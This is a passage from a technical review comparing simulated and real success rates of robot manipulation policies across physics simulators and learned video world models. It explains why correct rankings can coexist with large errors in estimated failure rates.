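Some of these mismatches are due to chance, because each policy made only one attempt per layout in each setting and does not act identically every time. A policy that succeeds half the time on some layout will often pass one attempt and fail the next, even if both are on the physical arm. But chance alone would produce similar numbers of mismatches in each direction, and here there were 57 in one direction and 10 in the other.

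Hickok names two physical differences that contributed to the gap between simulated and real results. The real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, and a rollout fails if the bin moves more than half an inch. GR00T put the single object in the bin in all nine simulated attempts but in only three of nine real ones, and five of the agent's 16 real failures involved knocking the bin. Many of the larger objects were also 0.7 to 0.9 times their real size in the simulator, which presumably made them easier to grip and fit into tight spaces.

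The bin explains only part of the gap. In Hickok's results for each task, simulated success averaged over the five policies was 27 points too high on the two bin tasks and 17 points too high on the three tasks without a bin. All five policies did better in simulation on those three tasks too, and their order was again the same in both settings.

Hickok recommends reading simulated success as an upper bound on real success. This held for each policy's overall rate, but only in one set of trials, and it may not hold in others. Even within those trials, it did not hold for every task. Galaxea 0.5 placed an object between two others in five of nine simulated attempts and six of nine real ones.

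### Similar kinds of failure at different rates

In a separate experiment, Hickok examined whether policies fail in the same ways in simulation and on the arm. This time the simulator and the arm ran different policies. Hickok trained one copy of GR00T N1.6 on real demonstrations for the arm, and another on half as much simulated data for the simulator. The attempts in each of the 906 pairs had the same task, instruction and objects, though the objects were not in exactly the same positions. Hickok labelled each failure by hand as a wrong object, a failed grasp or a bad placement.

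On the three tasks without a bin, the two mixtures of failures were fairly similar.

| Type of failure | Share of real failures | Share of simulated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 21% | 24% |
| Failed grasp | 24% | 35% |
| Bad placement | 55% | 41% |

The mix of failures also shifted in the same direction on the arm and in simulation as objects became less familiar. With objects from the training data, bad placements made up 69% of failures on the arm and 62% in simulation. With new types of object, those shares fell to 26% and 7%, and most failures were wrong object choices or failed grasps.

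Agreement on individual attempts was much weaker. Both policies failed in 144 cases, and the type of failure matched in 47% of them. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.17. This implies that chance alone would have produced matches in about 36% of cases. Some of the disagreement must come from the differences in training and object position, so the result does not test the simulator alone.

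The same caution applies to the success rates, which were 45% in simulation and 61% on the arm. The simulated rate was lower, whereas with the five identical policies it was higher. Because the training data differed, Hickok does not attribute the gap to the simulator. Even so, the two sets of success rates had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 across the 15 combinations of task and object familiarity, so the simulator was fairly good at showing which conditions are hard.

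X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar correlation, 0.84 between simulated and real scores, for a model trained only on real data. Before measuring it, the company adjusted the control settings of its simulated arms until they followed commands to within millimetres of the real ones. Because the correlation covers a single model, its points are tasks, and it measures how well the simulator separates easy tasks from hard ones for that model. This could help a developer decide which tasks to keep a robot away from, but it provides no evidence about how different policies rank.

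X Square Robot also ran four policies on a wide range of simulated tasks. The strongest policy failed in 46.1% of attempts under conditions like those in its training data and 65.7% under new ones, with the same physics engine. Failure rates can vary this much with conditions, and a paired trial measures the simulator's error only for the conditions it covers.

### Choosing between two candidates

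Nishizawa and colleagues designed YUBI-Real2Sim around the simplest ranking problem, picking the better of two policies. Their policies control two robot arms and use images from a fisheye camera on each wrist. The simulated background is made with Gaussian splatting, which represents a filmed scene as a very large number of soft coloured blobs that can be rendered from new viewpoints. The MuJoCo physics engine computes how the arms and objects move. The trials used three scenes on two kinds of robot, and three tasks: moving a cup, putting tape into a box and putting a pen into a box. Each task had two candidate policies, both based on π0.5.

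The policy that did better in reality also did better in the simulator in eight of the nine combinations of scene and task, even though the simulator's success rates were off by an average of 31 percentage points. A developer could reasonably use the simulator to decide which policy to try first, but would learn very little about how often that policy fails.

One simplification in the simulator suppresses failures caused by slipping, as Nishizawa and colleagues acknowledge. MuJoCo treats contacts as slightly soft, so a held object can gradually slide out of the gripper even when a real gripper would hold it. To avoid this, they attach the object to the gripper as soon as the inner surfaces of both fingers touch it. After that, the object cannot slip, however weak the grip.

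The rule may do little harm to the choice between two candidates, because both benefit from it. It could still mislead if one of them grips more securely, since a firmer grip doesn't improve its simulated results. The rule does more harm to an estimate of failure probability. If a policy lets the cup slip in 5% of real attempts, the simulated rate of slipping will be zero, however many attempts are run.

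Preventing slips can only make carrying easier, which by itself would tend to raise the simulated success rates. In the one combination that the simulator ranked wrongly, it greatly overestimated one candidate but slightly underestimated the other under the same grasping rule. Other differences between the simulator and reality must have offset the advantage for the underestimated candidate.

### What visual defects do to order and rates

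Backgrounds made by Gaussian splatting often have flaws where the camera did not film part of the room properly. Nishizawa and colleagues added such flaws on purpose to test their effect. They cut a smaller or larger hole in the ceiling, placed small floating blobs above the table at one of three heights, or warped the image of the table into low domes. The physics, objects, starting conditions and random seeds stayed the same, and each policy again made 80 simulated attempts.

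The defects changed the order very little. With either hole or any of the floating blobs, the simulator ranked the two candidates correctly in seven of the nine combinations instead of eight, and with the warped table it still did so in eight. The additional error was always in the tape task on a robot called TX-G2. In the undamaged simulator, the two candidates had succeeded at that task in 15 and 14 of 80 attempts, so their order had depended on a single rollout. With the smaller hole, they succeeded in one and nine attempts. If the candidates were equally good in that simulator, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 2% of the time, so the defect had turned a near tie into a fairly convincing but wrong ranking.

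Success rates were less stable. On the pen task in the scene called Duo, the better candidate succeeded in 25 of 80 attempts in the undamaged simulator, and the other candidate succeeded in one. With the larger hole in the ceiling, which the robot never touches, they succeeded in seven and four. The order was still right, but the hole had raised the better candidate's simulated failure rate from 69% to 91%.

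The larger hole also made the evidence for the order much weaker. A result of 25 against one is very unlikely to be chance, but seven against four could easily be. Across the nine combinations, this defect reversed only one order, but four differences were no longer statistically significant. Reporting only the number of correct choices would miss most of the change.

Building the background from less footage had similar effects. When Nishizawa and colleagues used only the central part of each fisheye image, all nine simulated orders stayed the same, but five differences were no longer significant. When they also discarded 30% of the frames at random, the simulated order was correct in only six of the nine combinations.

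To detect bad backgrounds without physical trials, the team tested five ways of predicting from image-quality scores whether a scene would rank the policies correctly. The best was correct in 32 of 45 cases, while assuming that every scene was reliable would have been correct in 35.

### Simulators that make policies look worse

The errors in *DREAM* mostly go in the opposite direction from Hickok's. *DREAM* builds a simulated copy of a workspace from a short video, mainly to generate training data. It checks the copy by training three kinds of policy on real demonstrations and running them in both the copy and the real workspace. The tasks were putting a block in a bowl and putting a banana and a peach on a plate. MMRV was 0 on both tasks, with Pearson correlations of 0.98 and 0.99.

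Simulated success was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than real success in five of the six pairings of policy and task. The two rates were equal in the sixth, where the policy SmolVLA did badly in both settings. Each rate comes from 15 trials, so each gap amounts to only one or two successes and could be due to chance. It is less likely that chance would put all five gaps in the same direction.

*POLARIS*, by Jain, Zhang and colleagues, compared five policies in six scenes, with 20 real attempts per policy in each scene. It also used Gaussian splatting, which can supply the moving view from a wrist camera that SIMPLER's copied backgrounds cannot. At first, the simulated results did not rank the policies accurately. The team suspected the cause was small visual differences, such as missing shadows, that people would hardly notice but that affect the policies.

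They therefore briefly trained each policy further on about 350 simulated demonstrations, mixed with nine times as much of its original data. The demonstrations came from other scenes and tasks, so their purpose was to accustom the policy to simulated images. After this, the average correlation with real performance was 0.83. Training for too long lowered the correlation again.

The policies on the real robot did not have this extra training. The difference may not affect the ranking much, as long as the training helps all the policies by similar amounts. But the simulated failure rate is that of a modified policy that nobody intends to deploy. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that there is "lots of room for improvement in matching absolute policy performance", and that one of the five policies transferred to the simulator less well than the others.

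Their scores are also hard to convert into failure probabilities because they include partial credit for steps such as reaching, lifting and placing an object. A policy could average 0.5 by finishing the task in half its attempts and completing no steps in the rest, which is a failure probability of 50%. It could also average 0.5 by completing half the steps in every attempt, which is a failure probability of 100%.

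Two further results show that policies' success rates in simulation can be a poor guide to how well the simulation ranks them. When Jain and colleagues randomly varied friction and mass by up to 20% and the arm's control settings by up to 10%, all the policies did worse in simulation, but the correlation with real performance stayed at 0.76 or above. They also trained and tested the policies on LIBERO, a popular simulated benchmark that does not copy the real test scenes. Nearly all succeeded 90 to 95% of the time there, although their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to good.

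### Seven tasks in one simulator

Ranawaka and colleagues published success rates in their simulator, SimFoundry, and in reality for 29 pairings of policy and task. Three policies attempted three multi-step tasks after extra training on 50 real demonstrations per task. Five general-purpose policies attempted four easier tasks without extra training. No policy was trained in the simulator. The MMRV values below are from the paper, and the errors in percentage points are calculated from its published success rates.

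| Task | MMRV | Mean absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Dishware | 0.000 | 47 | -47 |
| Store Marker | 0.000 | 39 | -39 |
| Throw Away Trash | 0.067 | 21 | -21 |
| Serve Fruits | 0.016 | 8 | +5 |
| Cup in Bowl | 0.016 | 15 | -15 |
| Marker in Cup | 0.008 | 2 | -2 |
| Clear Table | 0.016 | 10 | +8 |

The two tasks with a perfect MMRV have the largest errors. On Stack Dishware, π0 and π0.5 succeeded in every real attempt, but their simulated success rates were 34% and 64%. A developer looking only at the simulator would think that π0 fails about two times in three and that π0.5 is clearly better. The gap between the simulated rates doesn't affect MMRV because the two policies tied in reality.

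Errors averaged 36 points on the three multi-step tasks and 9 on the other four. One likely reason is that errors accumulate over steps. Suppose a task has three steps and a policy completes each one 95% of the time on the robot but 80% of the time in simulation. It would complete the whole task 86% of the time on the robot and 51% of the time in simulation, so a 15-point error per step becomes a 35-point error overall.

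Ranawaka and colleagues raised the mean correlation over these three tasks from 0.90 to 0.95 by starting the simulation with some steps already complete. In Store Marker, for example, the drawer was already open. The simulated success rates of the three policies rose from 4, 20 and 0% to 52, 76 and 36%, much closer to the real rates of 48, 60 and 32%. However, the real robot still had to open the drawer. The rates match more closely because the simulated task was easier than the real one, which happened to offset the simulator's underestimation of success. The shortened test may help with ranking, but it does not estimate the probability of failing the full task.

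The team also ran the same 29 pairings in POLARIS, without the extra training that its developers recommend. The average error, calculated from the published rates, was 39 percentage points, compared with 17 in SimFoundry. On Marker in Cup, π0.5 succeeded in 92% of real attempts and 4% of simulated ones. This shows how badly a capable policy can do in a simulator that looks realistic to people, though it is not a fair test of POLARIS as its developers intend it to be used.

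### Where the rates agree closely

Success rates in simulation can closely match real ones. In SimFoundry, five policies had real success rates of 40, 92, 28, 88 and 88% on Marker in Cup, and simulated rates of 40, 88, 28, 88 and 80%. Three of the five pairs were identical, and the largest difference was 8 points. *WorldComposer* (2026) also reports close agreement, for four kinds of policy on three tasks with varying amounts of change from the training conditions. The Pearson correlation was 0.91, but the better evidence of agreement is that the plotted points lie close to the line where simulated and real success rates are equal.

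A developer could not safely assume that a simulator accurate on one task would be accurate on another. The simulator that was nearly exact for Marker in Cup gave a success rate on Cup in Bowl that was 32 points too low for π0 and exactly right for GR00T N1.7. The two tasks look similar, and a developer could not have told from the simulated results alone that the rates for Cup in Bowl were much less accurate.

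Small errors also matter more when failures are less common. On Marker in Cup, π0.5 failed in 8% of real attempts and 12% of simulated ones. The gap is only four percentage points, but the simulated failure rate is 50% higher than the real one.

### The direction of the error

The type of training data seems to explain some of the difference between overestimates and underestimates. Hickok's policies learned from simulated demonstrations and did better in simulation, while the policies in *DREAM* learned from real demonstrations and mostly did better on the robot. A policy is likely to work best with images and movements like those in its training data.

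Ranawaka and colleagues make a more direct comparison by testing versions of π0.5 with both kinds of training on the same tasks. On Store Marker, the version trained on real demonstrations succeeded 20% of the time in simulation and 60% on the robot. Those rates were reversed for a version trained on simulated demonstrations with varied objects. On Throw Away Trash, the simulated success rate was 44 percentage points below the real one for the first version and 28 points above it for the second. The gap was largest for a two-armed robot whose policy had trained only in simulation, on a single version of the scene's objects. It threw away the trash in 97% of simulated attempts and in none of the real ones.

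Knowing the training data is still not enough to predict whether simulated success will be too high or too low. On Stack Dishware, the version of π0.5 trained on simulated demonstrations succeeded in 96% of real attempts and 88% of simulated ones. Among the 29 pairings from SimFoundry, none of which involved training in the simulator, simulated success was lower than real success in 16, equal in six and higher in seven. GR00T N1.7, for instance, cleared the table in 28% of simulated attempts and 8% of real ones.

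In simulation, a heavy bin or a grip that cannot slip makes the task easier, while simulated images can make it harder for a policy trained on real ones. The stronger effect differs between tasks, and even between policies on the same task, and the ranking metrics cannot show which it is.

Suppose a simulator shows a new policy failing in 20% of attempts. The real failure rate is between 29 and 51% if the simulator's errors are like those in Hickok's trials, and between 6 and 13% if they are like the underestimates of success in *DREAM*. The simulators ranked the policies correctly in both sets of trials (MMRV was 0), so a user cannot tell from a correct ranking whether to adjust the failure rate up or down.

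## Paired trials in learned video simulators

Learned video simulators also rank policies roughly correctly in most paired trials, but overestimate some success rates and underestimate others. Their errors arise differently because a video model predicts contacts from what usually happened in its training recordings, and a person or another model has to judge success from the images alone.

### How the test works

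Only the first image comes from a real camera. The policy chooses a few actions based on each image, the video model generates the frames that would follow, and the last of these becomes the policy's next camera image. Researchers call this a closed-loop test because the policy's actions influence the generated frames, which then influence its next actions.

In the surgical simulator that Zbinden and colleagues built, the video model generates 12 frames per cycle, and each frame covers a tenth of a second. An attempt to pass a needle through a practice pad can last 1,000 frames, or more than 80 cycles. Each cycle after the first starts from a frame that the model generated, so small errors can accumulate.

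Contact between the gripper and an object is especially hard to predict. *GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a gripper that misses an object. If the video still shows the object rising with the gripper, the policy may start carrying it, because its camera image suggests that the grasp worked. An error of a few pixels can then turn a failed rollout into a successful one. Video models are prone to this error because robot datasets contain mostly successful demonstrations and few missed grasps.

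### Errors in judging success

Scoring can add a further error even if the video is accurate. Suppose that a policy succeeds in a share S of the generated videos, and that the judge recognises a share a of these successes and wrongly accepts a share c of the failures. The reported success rate is then

aS + c(1 − S)

Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, used GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, as the judge. On recordings of a real robot, it recognised 81% of the successes and rarely accepted a failure. With a at 0.81 and c at 0, a policy that succeeds in 60% of the videos would get a reported rate of 49%. A policy that succeeds in 99% would get 80%, so its failure rate would look like 20% instead of 1%. Missed successes distort the results of good policies most, since nearly all of their videos are successes. The policies would still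 rank correctly if a and c were the same for all of them, because the reported rate would then rise in a straight line with the true rate.

Measured success rates also depend on how a judge's decisions are combined. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to examine every frame, and they count a rollout as a success if any frame passes. A failed rollout therefore has many chances to pass by mistake. If the classifier wrongly accepted one frame in a thousand, independently each time, a failed rollout of 200 frames would pass 18% of the time. The true figure would probably be lower, because neighbouring frames look alike and their errors tend to coincide. Liu and colleagues instead score short stretches of video, average the highest scores and compare the average with a fixed threshold. Lowering the threshold could raise the success rates without any change to the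 videos.

Judging a rollout also requires a rule for physically impossible events. Zbinden and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise physical anomalies, such as a gripper passing through an object. A rollout counts as a failure if an anomaly comes before the success. This avoids crediting the policy with an impossible success, but it can also count a defect in the video as a policy failure.

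In their study, simulated success rates were on average 14.0 percentage points too high when human raters did the scoring and 15.3 points too high when the classifier did. The classifier therefore added little to the average error.

### The Gemini Robotics trials

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (December 2025), the Gemini Robotics Team compared its video model with physical robots in more than 1,600 real trials. The policies, eight versions of the VLA Gemini Robotics On-Device, controlled the two-armed ALOHA 2 robot in five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box or a snack bar into the pocket of a lunch bag.

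The main comparison used 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The scenes varied in the objects' starting positions, the other items on the table and the backdrop. Some instructions were rephrased, and others contained typos, gave more or less detail, or were in another language. Each simulated rollout started from the first images that the robot's four cameras recorded in the matching real scene, and the video model generated all four views together.

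The video model ranked the eight policies accurately, and its success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. But the simulated rates were lower, so the model overestimated how often the policies fail.

The team refers to its discussion of the model's limitations for an explanation. Contact is difficult to simulate, particularly with small objects, and in one example a new object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. Errors like these could easily make a simulated rollout fail when the real one would have succeeded. But they don't fully explain the direction of the bias, because contact errors made the surgical simulator overestimate success.

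### Changed backgrounds, distractors and objects

The team also tested whether the model could predict the effect of unfamiliar conditions. An image editor altered the overhead camera's first image, and a version of the video model filled in the other three views to match. There were four kinds of change:

- a red, green or blue cloth in the background
- a soft toy 3 to 4 inches in size, as a distraction
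- a soft toy 10 to 12 inches in size
- a new object for the robot to handle, such as a pink kitchen brush or a toy jeep

The team then recreated the edited scenes with real objects as closely as it could, and ran five of the policies in them.

For the policy that had done best under ordinary conditions, the model correctly predicted that the soft toys would reduce its performance the least, the cloth more, and the new object the most. Across these conditions, r was 0.86 and MMRV was 0.06. The simulated success rates were again too low. The result can help decide what to work on next, but a correlation over so few conditions is only rough evidence of how accurate the model would be for a fifth kind of change.

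The videos also suggested why the policy had trouble with the new objects. When told to put the pink brush in a bowl, the policy reached for a more familiar object, a banana. This kind of failure is probably easier for a video model to show than a slipping grasp, because it depends mainly on where the arm goes.

The model also compared the five policies well under each kind of change, especially with the cloth and the soft toys. With new objects, all five had low success rates, so there was little difference between them to rank.

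### The search for unsafe behaviour

Image editing lets researchers test dangerous scenes without building them. The Gemini team used a language model to select scenes that paired a hazard, such as a knife or a person's hand, with an ambiguous instruction. The danger had to depend on both the image and the instruction. The team left out plainly unsafe requests, such as pouring bleach on an electronic device, because a separate filter could reject those without running the policy.

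In one simulated rollout, the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" and the gripper touched a human hand on its way to the block. In another, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it, which could break the screen. The team rebuilt both scenes with physical props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

These two cases are good evidence that the method can find real hazards before anyone gets hurt, but they do not give the probability of either hazard. The team chose the scenes for their danger, so even an exact count of unsafe rollouts among them would not show how often a robot would touch someone's hand in ordinary use. Repeating the cases on the robot also cannot reveal hazards that the simulator missed, because both cases came from the simulator. If a video wrongly showed the gripper stopping short of the hand, no one would have a reason to build the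 scene.

### Familiar and unfamiliar actions

Quevedo and colleagues found that the direction of the error can depend on how familiar a policy's actions are to the video model. They trained their system, later renamed WorldGym, on recordings of several kinds of robot and on data from the simulated benchmark LIBERO, including rollouts of the policy OpenVLA. They then tested OpenVLA in the video model, with and without random noise added to its actions, and compared the results with those from LIBERO's physics simulator rather than from real robots.

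| Policy and tasks | Success in LIBERO | Success in video model | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial tasks | 91% | 69% | -22 |
| OpenVLA, Object tasks | 72% | 56% | -16 |
| OpenVLA, Goal tasks | 56% | 28% | -28 |
| OpenVLA, Long tasks | 47% | 16% | -31 |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.1, all tasks | 9% | 50% | +41 |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.2, all tasks | 6% | 28% | +22 |
| OpenVLA with noise of 0.5, all tasks | 0% | 12% | +12 |

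The estimates were too low for the original policy and too high for the noisy versions. Quevedo and colleagues suggest that the model is more likely to generate false successes when the actions are unlike those in its training data. They also point out that the model correctly ranks the four sets of tasks by difficulty for the original policy, and correctly ranks the three noisy policies against each other.

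When results are averaged over the four sets of tasks, the video model wrongly ranks the least noisy version above the original policy. The original succeeds 67% of the time in LIBERO and 42% in the video model, while the least noisy version succeeds 9% of the time in LIBERO and 50% in the video model. The 50% estimate has a standard error of 15 points, so a repeat of the test might not reverse the two policies again. Even so, the video model failed to show the 58-point difference measured in LIBERO.

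Developers often compare a new policy with an existing one. If they trained the video model partly on rollouts of the existing policy, the model may underestimate that policy's success rate. It may overestimate the new policy's rate because the new policy acts differently, so the new policy could appear better just because the training data lacked its behaviour. Unlike a bias that all policies share, this error does not cancel in the comparison. The risk grows with the number of candidates, since picking the highest of many scores favours policies that the model overestimates. A good record at ranking older policies is therefore weak evidence that the model will rank a new kind of policy correctly.

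Random noise is a crude substitute for a new policy, because a competent policy would move smoothly and its actions might look more like the training data. Davies and colleagues report a more encouraging result from PrimeSim. They trained a policy inside their video model for 200 steps, which could have taught it to exploit the model's errors. The policy's success rate in LIBERO rose from 61.7% to 73.2%, and the video model's estimate rose from 60.1% to 71.9%. Both estimates were within two points of the LIBERO rates, but the test covered only one policy and a fairly short period of training.

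### Training the video model on failures

The surgical study shows how the choice of training data affects failure rates. Zbinden and colleagues tested three VLAs, each after half and full training, on a da Vinci surgical robot. The tasks were picking up a needle, handing it from one gripper to the other, passing it through a practice pad and tying a knot. Each policy attempted each task ten times on the real robot. The simulated attempts began from the first images of the real ones.

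The video model had learned from successful and failed attempts, and the team also trained a version without the failures.

| Video model and judge | Bias (points) | Mean r | Mean MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with failures, human raters | +14.0 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Trained with failures, classifier | +15.3 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Trained without failures, human raters | +32.5 | 0.62 | 0.15 |

Leaving out recordings of failures more than doubled the bias but barely changed MMRV. With a bias of 32.5 points, a policy that fails in half of its attempts in reality would, on average, seem to fail in about 18%. A researcher who looked only at MMRV might conclude that recordings of failures were hardly worth collecting.

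The videos sometimes wrongly showed a needle snapping into a misaligned gripper or falling out of a perfect grasp. False successes were more common, even though the training data included failures. In a smaller test on pig gallbladders, another policy succeeded in seven of nine real attempts and eight of nine simulated ones, but nine attempts are too few to show whether the bias was smaller.

### Errors for strong and weak policies

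Two studies from 2026 compare a new video model with an older or simpler one, using a physics simulator as the reference. Davies and colleagues ran eight versions of a policy from the same 300 starting states in LIBERO and in PrimeSim. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used RoboTwin 2.0, a simulator for two-armed robot tasks, with four VLAs and three tasks.

| Video model | Reference | Spearman | Pearson r | Mean absolute error (points) |
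|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrimeSim | LIBERO | 1.00 | 0.99 | 2.8 |
| Baseline for PrimeSim | LIBERO | 0.90 | 0.91 | 8.3 |
| DreamTrue | RoboTwin 2.0 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 7.1 |
| Baseline for DreamTrue | RoboTwin 2.0 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 12.9 |

The baseline for PrimeSim is a general video generator with extra training on LIBERO, and its errors grew as the policies improved. The three best policies succeeded 79, 82 and 85% of the time in LIBERO, while the baseline's estimates were 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7%. The baseline therefore ranked the best policy last of the three and put its failure rate at 33% instead of 15%. Davies and colleagues note that a model with this fault is of little use for choosing between good policies, which is what developers most need it for.

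The baseline for DreamTrue is Ctrl-World, an earlier video model for robots, and its largest errors were at the other end of the scale. The best-fit line through its estimates is

estimated success = 0.087 + 0.919 × true success

so a policy that never succeeds would appear to succeed about 9% of the time, while the estimate for one that always succeeds would be about right. Ctrl-World tended to show completed tasks after failed grasps. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared Ctrl-World and an early version of their own model with LIBERO. Both overestimated success, especially for the weaker versions of a policy, which made the gaps between versions look smaller than they were. Their finished model, which they trained to match the outcomes of recorded actions, came closer to the LIBERO rates.

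When deciding whether to deploy a policy, simulator errors matter more for strong policies than for weak ones, because a developer would not deploy a policy that usually fails, even if an error raised its success rate from 0 to 9%. PrimeSim's success rates were within seven percentage points of LIBERO's for every policy, but the strongest policy still failed 15% of the time, so PrimeSim's accuracy for a policy that fails 1% of the time is unknown.

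### Replaying recorded actions

DreamTrue was tested open-loop. The policies first ran in RoboTwin, and the video model then predicted the outcome of each rollout from its complete sequence of actions. People who did not know which model had made each video judged whether the task had succeeded. The policies never received the generated images, so an error in the video could not cause further mistakes in their actions.

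Each video corresponds to one known rollout, so the errors can be counted individually. Of 240 rollouts, 96 succeeded in RoboTwin and 144 failed. DreamTrue turned 12 of the failures into successes and 11 of the successes into failures. These errors almost cancelled, so the bias was only 0.4 points even though 23 outcomes were wrong. Ctrl-World had 26 false successes and 13 false failures, for a bias of 5.4 points.

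The cancellation depends on how often the policies fail. DreamTrue counted 11% of the successes as failures and 8% of the failures as successes. The formula for the judge's error also applies to the video model and the judge together, so if these error rates stayed the same for a policy that fails 5% of the time, its estimated failure rate would be about 15%. A bias close to zero for policies that fail in most of their attempts therefore does not guarantee accurate estimates for policies that seldom fail.

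*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also replayed recorded actions, but compared the results with trials on physical robots. It used six policies from RoboArena, a project that tests general-purpose policies on real robots at several sites, with the same 90 sessions for each policy. A video model, HF-WM, generated videos from the first image and the recorded actions, and the language model GPT-5 judged them. The estimated and real success rates had an r of 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002.

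The ranking agreement is very strong. An MMRV that low could result from a single simulated tie between two policies whose real results differed by one session in 90. But neither number measures whether the simulated failure rates matched the real ones.

Replaying recorded actions is also an easier test than running the policy in a closed loop. The robot chose those actions in response to real images, so they may contain clues to what happened. If it missed an object and reached for it again, the recording includes the second reach, whatever the simulated video shows. Replay also requires that the policy has already been run on a robot. The results support using HF-WM to predict the outcome of known actions, but they are less informative about a policy that has never controlled a robot.

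Both teams tried to reduce the bias towards success without recording more failures. They altered the actions in successful recordings and trained their models to produce physically plausible results for the altered actions, although a plausible failure may still differ from the one that would occur on the robot.

### When the reference is another simulator

Only the Gemini, surgical and HF-WM studies compared success rates in a video model with success rates on physical robots. WorldGym, GroundedDream, PrimeSim and DreamTrue used physics simulators as the reference. With a simulator, Davies and colleagues could run 2,400 reference rollouts from exactly matched starting states and score them with a program. The same number of rollouts would take weeks on a robot.

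However, the video model can inherit the reference simulator's errors. If its estimated success rates are within seven points of LIBERO's, and LIBERO's are within 20 points of a robot's, the estimates could be up to 27 points from the robot's. The gap between LIBERO and a robot can be large. A video model that perfectly reproduced the LIBERO scores in Jain and colleagues' trials would have made good and poor policies look almost equally reliable.

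## Experiments that alter the simulator or the test conditions

Paired trials can show that a simulator's success rates are wrong, but they seldom show why. To find the cause, researchers change one part of the simulator or the test conditions and run the same policies again. The change may affect the success rates, the policies' ranking, or both, and it often affects the two differently.

### SIMPLER's design and results

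Li and colleagues built SIMPLER in 2024 to reduce the two kinds of error they thought mattered most, those in how the simulated arm moves and those in how the simulated scene looks. To correct the movement, they replayed commands from recorded demonstrations and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the gripper followed the recorded path. To correct the appearance, they placed a photograph of the real room behind the simulated robot and objects, and took the colours of the objects and the arm from real images.

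Their main comparison used a Google robot and six policies: three versions of RT-1 from different points in its training, RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo-Base. The tasks were picking up an empty drinks can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers. Averaged over the three tasks, r was 0.924 and MMRV was 0.056. A common shortcut is to compare a policy's chosen actions with recorded demonstrations without running the policy. It did far worse, with an r of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375.

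Simulated and real success rates agreed less well than the policy rankings did. The mean absolute error, calculated from the published rates, was 14 percentage points, and the simulator underestimated success in 14 of the 18 pairings of policy and task. On the can task, the fully trained RT-1 succeeded 85% of the time on the robot and 86% in simulation. The version saved 15% of the way through training succeeded 92% of the time on the robot but only 71% in simulation, so its simulated failure rate of 29% was more than three times its real rate of 8%. In an appendix, Li and colleagues report statistically significant differences between simulated and real success for three of the six policies on the can task, three on the moving task and two on the drawers.

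The operators stopped the real drawer trials of the earliest RT-1 policy after two attempts because it might have damaged the robot. The policy succeeded 14% of the time in simulation, and a developer could not have inferred the risk of damage from that figure.

### Changing what the policy sees

Li and colleagues then removed parts of their visual corrections and tested the fully trained RT-1, the 15% version and RT-1-X on the drawers.

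| Photograph as background | Drawer colours matched | Arm colours matched | MMRV | Mean absolute error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.087 | 27.2 |
| No | Yes | No | 0.087 | 26.6 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.087 | 27.2 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.087 | 32.8 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.087 | 19.8 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.142 | 25.3 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.050 | 13.6 |

Five of the seven settings have the same MMRV, although their average errors range from 19.8 to 32.8 points. The MMRV is the same because all five rank the policies correctly at opening drawers but wrongly rank RT-1-X first at closing them, even though it came last on the real robot. Across these five settings, the fully trained RT-1 failed to close the drawer in 15 to 37% of simulated attempts, compared with 7% of real ones.

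Making the simulated images more realistic did not always bring the results closer to the real ones. Adding matched drawer colours to the photographic background made both the policy ranking and the failure rates less accurate, while matching the arm as well gave the best result. Li and colleagues suspect that inconsistency between parts of the image can disturb a policy.

In simulation, the colour of the arm affected Octo-Base much more than RT-1-X. Li and colleagues confirmed this on the real robot, where nobody had yet seen the weakness, by covering its arm in gift wrap. Octo-Base's success rate at picking up the can fell from 29% to zero, and RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%. The drops are similar in percentage points, but Octo-Base lost all its successes while RT-1-X kept about two thirds.

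The simulator also ranked disturbances fairly well by how much harm they do. For a version of RT-1 trained without artificially varied images, it put five kinds of change in the same order of severity as earlier real trials on tabletop tasks. Moving the camera lowered the success rate by 47 points in simulation and 46 in reality. New table surfaces lowered it by 14 points in simulation but 39 in reality, so the simulator greatly underestimated how often the policy would fail on an unfamiliar table, even though it ranked the changes correctly.

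Later work supports the emphasis on images. Jain and colleagues ran policies with a real robot's movements but simulated images, and concluded that visual differences were the main source of error in POLARIS. They also rendered their scenes in four ways, ranging from Gaussian splatting to surfaces with no texture. Once the policies had been trained further on simulated images, their scores correlated reasonably well with real ones in all four versions, and best with Gaussian splatting. The order of the policies was fairly robust to poorer image quality, as it was when Nishizawa and colleagues added defects to their backgrounds.

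### Changing the physics and the controls

SIMPLER's policy rankings changed little when Li and colleagues varied mass and friction. They varied the can's mass from 10 to 80 grams and the gripper's friction by a factor of eight. MMRV was 0.031 in all 16 combinations, and r stayed between 0.957 and 0.990. When they varied the drawers' friction by a factor of 16, MMRV changed in only one of six settings, from 0.055 to 0.105. Individual success rates moved by up to 15%, which could change whether a policy meets a required success rate of 92%.

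Errors in the arm's movement disrupted the policy ranking more. MMRV on the can task was 0.031 with the tuned joint settings. It rose to 0.070 with settings that doubled the tracking error and to 0.100 with settings that tripled it.

The largest change was replacing the physics engine. Li and colleagues rebuilt SIMPLER, which normally runs on SAPIEN, in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. For this comparison, they averaged over many random backgrounds, lighting conditions and table surfaces instead of matching the real scene.

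| Policy, can task | Real success | SAPIEN | Isaac Sim |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, 15% trained | 92% | 81% | 44% |
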